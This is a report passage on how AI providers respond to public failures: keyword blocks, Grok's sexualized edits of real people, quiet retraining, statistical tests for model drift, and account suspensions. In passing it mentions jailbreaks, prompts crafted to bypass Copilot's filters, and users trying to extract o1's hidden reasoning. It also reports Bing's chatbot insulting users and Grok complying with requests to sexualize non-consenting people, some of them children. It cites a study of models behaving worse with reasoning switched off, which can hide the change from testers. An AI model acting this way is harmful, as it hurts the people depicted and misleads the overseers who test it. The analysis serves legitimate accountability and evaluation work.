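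More than two years later, Wired tested the app with 40,000 images of animals. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports that the app readily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Evidently, the software could recognize monkeys, but Google had blocked certain search words. Google confirmed this to Wired and said that image labeling was "nowhere near perfect".

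In May 2023, the New York Times tested Google Photos on a collection of 44 images. The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. It found no baboons either, which suggests that Google had widened the block since 2018. The collection was small, so that comparison is shaky, but Google's explanation also suggests a broad block. The company said it had prevented the app from labeling anything as a monkey or an ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

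Apple's photo app had much the same gap. A search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 587* adds that Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals in the test and that Amazon's labels were too general. Apple declined to comment, so we can only make a reasonable guess at its reason.

Blocking the label "gorilla" seems to have stopped the app from applying it to people. But the block also prevents outsiders from checking whether Google delivered the deeper fix it promised, because users would see the same empty results whether the classifier can now tell people from apes or still confuses them as often as it did in 2015. People who photograph gorillas apparently could not search for them at any time in the eight years before the 2023 test, and Wired and the New York Times both found that searches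 for chimpanzees also returned nothing.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It answered "I'm unable to produce a response" and the chat ended, so users had to open a new one, according to *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024). Tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the name could end the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt. The names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley had the same effect.

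The block almost certainly came from a rule in the ChatGPT apps that matched particular strings of text. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer" and other similar spellings. OpenAI's API was unaffected, as Willison noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, so the refusal can't have come from the model weights alone.

OpenAI told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. According to ZME Science, "David Mayer" worked again less than a day later, but at least six other names still produced the error. OpenAI then confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged the name, and said that ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. Mind Matters reports that the company would not give more detail about the tools or the process.

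Willison observed that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; ChatGPT had invented lurid claims about him in 2023. So OpenAI may have blocked the names to prevent more false statements. But it confirmed only the privacy explanation, and only for Mayer, whose case may have been unrelated to any complaint.

The block left gaps in the protection against defamation while stopping legitimate uses. It did not protect Hood in services that developers had built on the API, and a question that misspelled his name could presumably still produce false claims if the answer repeated the misspelling. Because the block matched only names, it also affected other people who shared them. A student who pasted in an article on internet law that cited Zittrain would have lost the whole conversation, even if the question wasn't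 about him.

OpenAI's quick fix removed one mistaken entry from the list. It didn't address the model's tendency to make things up about real people, and the company didn't claim that it did. For the people on the list who had been the subject of false claims, having the model say nothing about them may have been the best remedy available, because a provider can add a name to a list in minutes but can't easily retrain a model to say only true things about one mayor.

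### Microsoft's limits on Bing, Copilot and Designer

Microsoft's first big block limited the length of conversations. In February 2023, its new Bing chatbot insulted some users and, during a two-hour exchange, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and on February 17 it limited chats to five turns (a question and its answer) per session and 50 per day.

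Microsoft's five-turn limit did not depend on recognizing a bad prompt, so users couldn't get around it by rewording. But it could not prevent a bad reply in the first five turns, and it cut off people using long chats for ordinary research. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June. The increases suggest that the company had either reduced the problem by other means or become more willing to tolerate it, but they don't show which.

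A year later, Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot, and users were posting prompts that made it claim to be an all-powerful being that people must worship. In late February 2024, Microsoft said it had strengthened its safety filters to detect and block such prompts, which it described as deliberately crafted to bypass them. This remedy was more targeted than the 2023 turn limit but less visible, because users couldn't tell how many harmless prompts the new filters blocked, and Microsoft gave no figures.

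The following month, a Microsoft engineer named Shane Jones publicly warned that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexual images from innocuous prompts, including demonic scenes in response to "pro-choice". CNBC published his findings on March 6. Two days later, CNBC found that Designer now refused "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, but still produced the kind of unrequested gore Jones had complained about, such as bloody scenes for the prompt "car accident". The block also meant that someone making a poster for either side of the abortion debate could no longer use the obvious words.

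### xAI's limits on Grok's image editing

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. On January 9, 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make such images there, and free users could turn to Grok's separate app and website.

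On January 14, X went further and announced that the Grok account on its platform would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

The measure was only partly effective. Later that month, Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to sexualize them. It complied with most of the requests, including many in which they had said that the person did not consent. Grok's public account on X, however, was producing fewer of these images, so victims were less likely to see them spread in public replies, which had been much of the harm. People could still make the images in private and post them elsewhere.

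Restricting image generation on X to subscribers blocked many harmless uses, since free users lost ordinary image generation because of one kind of abuse. The January 14 rule targeted the harm much more closely, but it still stopped some legitimate edits, such as a swimwear designer trying a new pattern on a photograph of a consenting model. The Reuters tests should have gone much better if xAI had changed the model so that it would not sexualize real people, so a deeper fix had not reached the chatbot by the end of January.

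### When a crude block is the right response

The main argument for a crude block is that it is faster than a proper repair. Suppose a thousand people a day see a dangerous answer and the repair will take 30 days. If the provider waits, 30,000 people will see the answer. A filter that catches only 70% of the wordings is bad by most standards, but putting it up on the first day would reduce the 30,000 to 9,000. The provider can work on the repair while the block is in place, so it rarely has to choose between them.

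One kind of error can also do much more harm than the other. Someone who can't get an AI summary of liver-test ranges can read the hospital's web page instead, but someone who wrongly believes that their results are normal may miss treatment. Google made this argument about its gorilla label, and it is hard to dispute for the first months after Alciné's post. Hebditch, who had criticized the liver summaries, called their removal "excellent news" but warned that a differently worded question might still produce a misleading summary.

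Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to go further and disable Overviews, or have them refer people to a doctor, whenever a health question becomes too complex or risky. Their results support this more for complex questions than for risky ones. Overviews scored 76.7% for accuracy and completeness on simple questions, against 28.8% and 35.7% on those of medium and high complexity, although the physicians' criteria for simple questions were more general and therefore easier to meet. But Overviews scored higher on high-risk questions (52.4%) than on low-risk ones (26.7%), largely because they were good at recognizing emergencies. They directed people to medical care with the right urgency in 94.9% of those cases.

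A block on every risky health question would therefore remove some of the most useful answers, including ones that tell people to call an ambulance. A fixed message to seek help can't tell an emergency from a mild complaint, and sending everyone to a hospital has drawbacks too, though one could argue that this is still better than being wrong in 5% of emergencies. A provider that wants to block by topic has to compare the answers it will remove with what people will see instead.

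The value of an exact-match block also depends on who types the phrase. Google wrote that "practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Most people who typed the question afterward presumably wanted to see the funny answer, not follow it, so blocking it spared Google some embarrassment but protected hardly anyone. By contrast, worried patients do ask the liver questions, but they also use dozens of other wordings that a short list won't contain.

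The argument from urgency weakens over time. It justified dropping the gorilla label in 2015, when Google had no better remedy ready, but it doesn't explain why a search still returned nothing in 2023. By then Google was defending the block as a permanent trade-off, which requires different evidence. The company could have kept the block in place while testing its current system on a large set of photographs, then published how often the classifier still mistook people for apes. A rate close to zero would have been a reason to restore the label. If the rate was high, users would at least have learned that the promised repair had not worked.

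## Quiet retraining and how outsiders can detect it

When a provider retrains a model to correct a wrong answer, users see only a better answer, with no refusal or missing panel. The improvement could also come from luck or an unrelated new version. In early 2022, several careful people misread such a change in GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model.

Gary Smith, an emeritus economics professor, asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two of its four answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" He published these in January as evidence that the model understood nothing. On March 18 he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. He then tried new questions, such as whether a banana or an angry cat is easier to catch. GPT-3 answered that bananas are easier because they are smaller. By the next day, its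 answer mentioned that cats are more agile.

Smith had read that about 40 contractors labeled training data for OpenAI, and he concluded in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand. The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the theory on his blog, under a title about an army of humans fixing bad answers. OpenAI then told a reporter that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith said he had been mistaken, although the overnight change still puzzled him. Gelman retitled his post and added a correction.

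### Luck, a new model or hired hands

Random sampling could easily explain the result on the stairs question. One of the four January answers was plainly right. If that were the true rate, two right answers in a row would occur by chance only 1 time in 16 (1/4 × 1/4), which would be decent evidence of a change. But four answers are too few to establish the rate. They are consistent with any rate from about 1% to 81%, and at 81% two right answers in a row would be the most likely result.

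A better calculation uses only Smith's six answers, three of which were right, instead of assuming a rate. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 possible pairs of answers was equally likely to be the March pair. Three of those pairs contain only right answers, so the chance that both March answers would be right is 1 in 5.

Selection makes a coincidence even more likely, because Smith retested questions that GPT-3 had already gotten wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 40 questions correctly half the time. A critic asks each question once, publishes the 20 or so failures and retries them two months later. About ten will now come out right, even though the model hasn't changed. The stories that reach readers are also selected. If 1,000 people each retry a favorite failure with a 1-in-16 chance of a misleading success, about 62 will have an apparent fix to report.

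But luck does not explain all of Smith's results. In January he asked eight times why Donald Trump's tweets of the word "great" were correlated with temperatures in Pyongyang, and got eight silly answers. In March, GPT-3 replied every time that there was no known reason. Smith didn't say how many times he asked in March, but if it was only three, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 165 chance of this split arising by luck. He later said that some questions got one answer repeatedly on March 18 and a different one repeatedly on March 19.

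A change of default model fits these results much better. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced on January 27, between Smith's two rounds of tests, that models called InstructGPT had become the default on its API. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 to continue text, so it processed a question like the start of a web page and predicted what might come next. InstructGPT was trained further to answer the question. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) compares their responses to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might list other things to explain, such as gravity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon and took pictures. Smith presumably moved to the new default too, especially since he had to open a new account in March.

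The overnight change probably came from a second switch that Smith didn't know about, to text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI was introducing that month. Someone who ran Smith's prompts on both versions found that his March 18 answers resembled those of the older text-davinci-001, and his March 19 answers resembled those of text-davinci-002.

Hand correction is an unlikely explanation, because workers would have had to pick a handful of questions out of all the API's traffic and replace the answers within a day. Smith thought a slightly changed question confirmed his theory. On March 19, he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and GPT-3 still gave an evasive answer. But another user who repeated that question got seven different answers, most of them in favor of the match, so one evasive reply is weak evidence.

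Fine-tuning on users' prompts is harder to rule out, because OpenAI did it. Its labelers wrote example answers to customers' prompts and ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the results. Smith was right that people had written some of the training answers. But the prompts came from people using an earlier version of InstructGPT, deployed in January 2021. InstructGPT had also been in testing for over a year when it became the default, so Smith's January article is very unlikely to have prompted its training.

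We know less about text-davinci-002. According to a reply in OpenAI's forum announcement *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, OpenAI trained it on additional data from as late as June 2021, so it was more than a slightly modified text-davinci-001. OpenAI could also have added some recent user prompts, but it could not realistically have built and released a new model overnight in response to questions that Smith first typed on March 18.

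One forum commenter remained suspicious because the question "Does grape juice taste better if you add sour milk?" produced Smith's March 19 answer word for word on every attempt, even at the highest temperature setting, which makes sampling most random. A reworded question got a longer and more hedged reply. The commenter concluded that people had supplied some of the answers. Memorization would explain the repeated answer, but so would the model having become very confident about questions of this type, and the commenter had noticed that the new model's answers varied less in general. Telling the two explanations apart would have required asking equally odd, unpublished questions several times each.

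### Designing a fairer test

Most of the confusion in 2022 came from things a tester can control. The settings, including the temperature, system prompt and conversation format, need to stay the same on both dates. The tester should also record the exact model version, because some API names refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while others refer to a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. If the old version is still available, the best comparison is to run both versions on the same day.

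A tester needs more trials to detect a smaller change. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), detecting a fall in the failure rate from 75% to 25% takes about 15 trials on each date, and detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 390. Smith had four trials in January and two in March, fewer than either change requires.

Paraphrases add less information than their number suggests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases for most questions but treats each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit. The reason is that answers to paraphrases of one question tend to go right or wrong together. If *n* questions have *m* paraphrases each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is *ρ*, the effective sample size is

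*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 30 questions, six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers are worth about 51 independent ones.

Kaplan also runs what he calls a null test, comparing two batches of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a claimed change has to be clearly larger than that noise. A tester who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed.

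The four-part test already compares the published wording with new variants that rely on the same weakness. To find out why an answer improved, the tester also needs controls, which are unrelated questions the old model failed too. The tester must keep both the variants and the controls private. The possible explanations for the improvement then predict different results.

| Explanation | Published wording | Fresh variants | Unrelated controls |
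|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | No lasting change | No lasting change | No lasting change |
| A generally better model | Improves | Improve | Improve |
| Training that fixed the reported weakness | Improves | Improve | Little change |
| Training on the exact wording, or a handwritten answer | Improves | Little change | Little change |

The controls must be selected the same way as the published questions. If the tester picks published questions because the model failed them once, but picks controls at random, the published ones will seem to improve more through luck alone. When both groups consist of questions the model once failed, the tester can subtract the controls' improvement from that of the published questions. If the published questions improve from 25% correct to 90% and the controls from 25% to 80%, only about ten points need an explanation specific to the published questions.

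Even a perfect version of this test can't distinguish narrow training from a handwritten answer, so it could never have proved Smith's theory. And if a provider releases a better model that it has also trained on reported failures, the results will reflect both.

### Alexander and Marcus on corrected answers

Later in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed about what corrected answers mean. Marcus, partly with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and argued that such models lacked any real grasp of the world. For *My Bet*, Alexander retried some of them on a newer GPT-3. By his count, it got five to seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored 4.5 out of six on questions that the first GPT-3 had failed.

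Alexander attributed the improvement to size. He argued that larger models with more training learn more of the patterns in text, so mistakes of this type tend to disappear within a version or two. One of the corrected questions was where someone's clothes are if they dropped them at the dry cleaner's yesterday and haven't picked them up. If Alexander is right, the newer model should also do better on unpublished questions about where other objects are. He tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's to check whether OpenAI had added the originals by hand, and reported that it hadn't.

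Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that a right answer to any given example had become more likely. He attributed this mainly to larger collections of text, which let the model match longer sequences of words without understanding them. He also said OpenAI might have added specific examples to the training data, which outsiders could not check because the data is secret. If he is right, the dry-cleaner answer is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next question about lost objects. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find some.

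The deciding evidence would therefore be how much the improvement carries over to new questions of the same type, but neither man published that figure. The available evidence counts somewhat against deliberate correction of individual examples. Marcus and Davis had published a question in 2020 about a lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit, and in the newer GPT-3's answer the lawyer still wore it to court. On a question about a dining table too wide for the doorway, GPT-3's answer was to serve dinner in the dining room when Smith tried it, and to take the legs off the table when Alexander did. A stored answer would presumably have been the same both times.

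Examples can also enter training data by accident. Marcus and Davis's 2020 article was on the web, and OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on data that ran into 2021. That data may have included their questions along with their explanation of the right answers. Outsiders can't tell this from a deliberate fix by looking at the model's answer to a published question.

Davis also noted that Alexander had retested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could not have detected any that got worse. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Of the 40 questions that the old version failed, the new one will get about 24 right. A critic who retests only those 40 will report that the provider has fixed 60% of the failures. But the new version will also fail about 24 of the 60 questions that the old one got right, so the total hasn't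 changed. When Davis reran the full set from the 2020 article, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but some answers had got worse.

Later models could answer much harder questions than these. This supports Alexander's prediction that the mistakes would disappear, but it does not show how OpenAI corrected any particular one.

### Famous puzzles and their variants

The same issue returned when people asked models how many r's are in "strawberry" and many answered two. People usually blame tokenization. A model receives a word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it has to learn each token's spelling separately. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) points out that GPT-4 splits "strawberry" differently depending on capitals, spaces and punctuation. The 16 forms listed in the paper use 22 distinct tokens.

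Rabe and colleagues write that many models have improved on the famous "strawberry" question over time, but that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants. Training on the exact wording would produce this pattern. But they give examples rather than failure rates, so their evidence can't show how much of the improvement is specific to "strawberry". Models may also have learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss it.

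An experiment with two small models shows why the strawberry question is a poor test even if nobody has trained on it. The models differed only in whether their input included information about each token's spelling. On the strawberry question, the ordinary model answered two and the spelling-aware model correctly answered three. On 2,450 counting questions about other words, the spelling-aware model got 27.4% right, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary one. It had improved, but a user who tried only "strawberry" would have wrongly concluded that it could count letters reliably.

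A good variant is as hard as the original puzzle but worded differently. For the strawberry puzzle, a tester should use other words with repeated letters, and include words with one, two and four r's in case the model has only learned to answer "three". In a later puzzle, users ask for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. A fair test would ask for other missing emoji and for some that do exist, because a model that always said the emoji didn't exist would pass the first half.

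Another viral question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. A tester could replace the car with a bicycle that needs repair, or ask about someone who only wants to pay a bill at the car wash and can leave the car at home. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash would get the original question right and the bill-paying version wrong.

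Retraining on reported failures can generalize well, at least in some settings. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They gave each defense a single example of each jailbreak strategy, used a language model to generate many similar attacks, and adapted the defense to those. Their best method cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the types of jailbreak it had seen and more than 15-fold for unseen types.

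A fifteenfold reduction on unseen attacks is a large gain from so few examples, and it is good evidence that a provider can learn more from a viral failure than one corrected answer. If an attack originally worked 30% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave about 0.1% for seen types, while a fifteenfold reduction would leave 2% for unseen ones, so a tester who tried only the seen types would greatly overestimate the defense. The method trained an input classifier, not the chat model, so it was a prompt block in this report's terms. The attacks and models date from 2024, so the exact factors probably don't apply to current ones.

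### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

Retraining can also change answers that nobody complained about, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in 2025. The best-known early study of such drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could run them under the same settings, which Smith could not do without two dated versions.

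One task was to say whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the first results, in which GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money, and took this as confirmation.

But every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argue that neither version was really checking for divisors, so the models' behavior had changed but their capability (what they can do when suitably prompted) had not.

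Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, but by much less, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two teams chose different composites, which can explain why GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March even though Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March model could recognize an even number as composite. The two results can both be right, but neither measures mathematical ability in general.

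Chen and colleagues also found part of the cause. Their prompts told the models to think step by step, and by June GPT-4 had stopped following that instruction, so its average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four. The instruction had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. A user whose prompts depended on that instruction would have seen a real decline, even if other prompts could still produce the old performance.

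None of this shows why OpenAI made the change. It may have trained the model to be brief, or the brevity may have been an unintended effect of other training. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse overall, but thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

Tests repeated over many months can help to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's performance over several months and found that it changed in steps, notably from March to April and from June to July. Some of the gains didn't last. On an emotion-recognition test, its score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) rose from 24.90 in June to 28.88 in July, then fell to 25.10 in September. Anyone who compared only June and September would have seen little change.

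### Watching a model continuously

Newer methods can detect far smaller changes and are cheap enough to run all year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the hardware and the other requests the server is handling vary.

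The method therefore collects several replies on each of two dates and averages the values for each token on each date. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two dates' averages across all tokens. The method then shuffles the replies between the dates many times. If the shuffled data rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, something has probably changed. In experiments on open models, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

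Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) from ten providers for more than four months. On 14 endpoints run by Fireworks, they detected nine changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking. Most of these changes may have been unrelated to complaints. The test responds to any systematic difference, including new hardware, a compressed copy of the model or a reworded system prompt, and doesn't distinguish between them.

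Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 of them. The operator has to set a stricter threshold or confirm each alarm with new samples. Some tests also need token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

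*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the tokens that the model writes, without access to their probabilities. Its method searches for prompts on which different outputs are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift the answers. In tests, it performed about as well as methods with access to the probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that used only the output. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares linguistic features of two large collections of a model's writing. Short collection periods are safer, since the provider may change the model while the tester is still collecting text, which blurs the comparison.

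Monitoring can show when a model changed, but testers still need to ask it ordinary questions to find out how its behavior changed. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. According to Kaplan, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI could point that name to an updated version, so developers might have received the new behavior without changing their code.

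Kaplan's own experiments show that testers can also miss a change if they test a model only with its reasoning on. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether they became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved no worse than a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share of its training data exceeded three-quarters, but with reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as that share grew.

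If this also happens in large commercial models, which Kaplan did not test, a provider could retrain a model after a viral failure and get good results in the default mode while the old behavior remained in a faster mode with little or no reasoning, so testers should try both modes.

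## Suspending accounts

Suspending an account does not change the product, so it removes the cause of a failure only when that cause was the account holder, such as a customer who used a working product to aim a gun.

Providers suspend accounts for at least four reasons. A user may have exposed a failure, or misused a product that was working normally. A deployer may have built a service that failed in public. The provider may also have mistakenly suspended someone who broke no rule. The account holder may see a similar message in each case, often with no reason given, and everyone else has little evidence beyond that person's story and the timing.

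### Midjourney and the film stills

Midjourney sells subscriptions to an AI image generator. In December 2023, the concept artist Reid Southen tried its new version 6 and got pictures nearly identical to stills from well-known films, including *Joker*. He posted examples on X. According to Marcus, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted his image history the same day. Marcus called this retaliation and took it as a sign of guilt.

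Marcus and Southen then investigated together. They report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the single word "screencap", with no film named, was enough to produce close copies of film frames. Southen posted more results from a new account, and Midjourney banned that one too. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and lost both. Midjourney did not refund his subscription fees.

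Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently changed its terms of service. Under the new terms, users must not "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", and could face legal action or a permanent ban if they did. Southen said the change came within 48 hours of his report and the first ban, according to Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*.

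Midjourney stated no motive for the bans, but it had an arguable case for them. Artists had already sued the company, and Southen was deliberately producing and publishing images that looked infringing. Marcus's post about the first ban quoted a passage on infringement from the terms in force at the time, so Midjourney could say that Southen had broken them. It couldn't use the new clause to justify that ban because, by Marcus and Southen's account, the clause was added later. The bans on his replacement accounts are also weaker evidence of retaliation than their number suggests, since a company that has banned someone will usually ban any new account it recognizes as theirs.

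The timing makes it likely that Southen's posts led to the first ban. Midjourney's staff may have wanted to punish a critic, or the posts may have alerted them to a violation that they would have acted on no matter who committed it. Southen told Xfire that other people were posting similar images and that Midjourney chose him "because I was critical of them".

Comparing critics with admirers who posted similar images is the right approach, but Southen gave no figures. Suppose ten people had posted near-copies of film stills to complain and ten had posted them because they liked the pictures. Retaliation would be hard to deny if Midjourney had banned nine of the complainers and one of the admirers, but if it had banned nine from each group, Southen would have been one of many. One banned critic and an unknown number of unbanned admirers leave the question open, particularly since Southen's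 posts got far more attention.

The bans did nothing to stop the images. Marcus and Southen write that within two days of their original report, other people had widely reproduced the problem with other trademarked characters and in other languages. They also found it in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, where one user's prompt first produced pictures of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO and later got a refusal, which looks like a prompt block. Such a block has the usual gaps, but unlike a ban, it acts on the output that people complained about.

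### Tim Boucher and the beach party

Midjourney's rules also prohibit nudity. Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada, was making images for a book when he found that the prompt "dystopian resort" could produce nude images he hadn't asked for. He saw no good way to report this privately. He told Thalen, in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, that the company's only email address was for billing and that the company sent people with any other problem to a chat server with about 17 million users.

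Boucher wrote about the flaw on Medium and then took it to The Debrief, a news site, which easily reproduced it with the prompt "beach party" and published an article on February 1, 2024. Less than 24 hours later, Boucher woke to a message that Midjourney had banned him. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that the company gave him no reason. He asked for a refund, copies of his images, and the data and explanation that he believed Canadian privacy law entitled him to. He had received no reply when The Debrief published its story about the ban, and Midjourney did not respond to either publication.

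After the ban, the Daily Dot, where Thalen worked, opened its own account and tried prompts such as "beach party photos". The prompts did not trigger Midjourney's filters, and the generator produced multiple realistic images of bare-breasted women. In Boucher's case, then, there is direct evidence that the failure continued after the person who reported it was banned.

Midjourney could again point to its rules. It acknowledged in its guidelines that prompts would "occasionally" produce such pictures by accident, and asked users to "self-police" by deleting them at once. Boucher had instead repeated the prompts and published the results. The timing may also have an innocent explanation. The Debrief ran tests with Boucher's help on January 31, the day before its article appeared. If those tests went through his account, the suspension may have been an automated response to a burst of nude images,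 not a reaction to the article. This is a guess, but it can't be ruled out because Midjourney has not commented.

Even if Midjourney applied its rule exactly as written, users would have no permitted way to document the problem, because they would have to delete every bad image immediately.

### Misuse, and research that resembles it

In July 2023, another Midjourney user made realistic pictures showing politicians having affairs. The user titled the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry" and wanted to draw attention to misinformation. Midjourney removed the account for violating its policies. It had a much stronger justification than in Boucher's case, because the pictures showed real people and anyone could repost them without the title or the warning.

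In other cases, research and misuse differ only in what the user plans to do with the answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model code-named Strawberry, in September 2024. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, but OpenAI hid that text and showed users a summary written by a second model. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* describes emails that OpenAI sent to people who tried to see the hidden text. OpenAI accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warned that they could lose access to the model for further violations.

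These were only threats of suspension. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a similar sequence, in which a user who keeps breaking the rules after a warning may face further restrictions or permanent deactivation. A user who thinks a warning was wrong can appeal through a link in the email, an option Midjourney did not give Boucher.

OpenAI had given two reasons for hiding the model's reasoning. Its developers could monitor the unfiltered reasoning without having to make it fit for users to read, and competitors couldn't copy it. Both are reasons to stop people from extracting the reasoning, but neither explains why a harmless mention of it should count as a violation. Some users said they got a warning for typing "reasoning trace", and others said they got one for "reasoning" alone. If they were right, OpenAI was using something like a keyword filter, which risks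 catching harmless requests. But users who were warned could only guess which prompt had caused it.

One recipient was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying a series of jailbreaks. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* quotes his protest, "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" He may well have been, but a competitor who wanted to copy the model could have sent the same prompts. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have needed to know who Figueroa was and what he did with his results.

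The case of the voice-controlled rifle was much simpler. In January 2025, a viral video showed an engineer known online as STS 3D speaking commands to ChatGPT as a mounted rifle aimed and fired at nearby walls. OpenAI cut off his access. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* explains that the company's rules prohibited using its products to develop or use weapons. The model hadn't malfunctioned. It had turned speech into instructions for a machine, an ordinary use of the service, but the engineer had chosen to connect it to a rifle.

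Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* also quotes OpenAI's statement, which began "We proactively identified this violation of our policies". The company added that it had notified the engineer before Futurism, Tangermann's publication, contacted OpenAI. The statement doesn't show whether OpenAI acted before the video went viral, because the company could truthfully have said the same thing if it had first learned of the rifle from the video and moved quickly.

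Cutting off the engineer's access addressed OpenAI's part in the cause but did less about the general danger. Gizmodo pointed out that many open-source models could do the same job, and their users need no account that anyone could suspend.

### When a deployer's product fails

A provider can also suspend a business that builds on its model. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the startup behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024) called it the first time OpenAI had acted against a developer for breaking its rules on misuse. Dean.Bot was behaving as intended, so this was more like the rifle case than a product failure.

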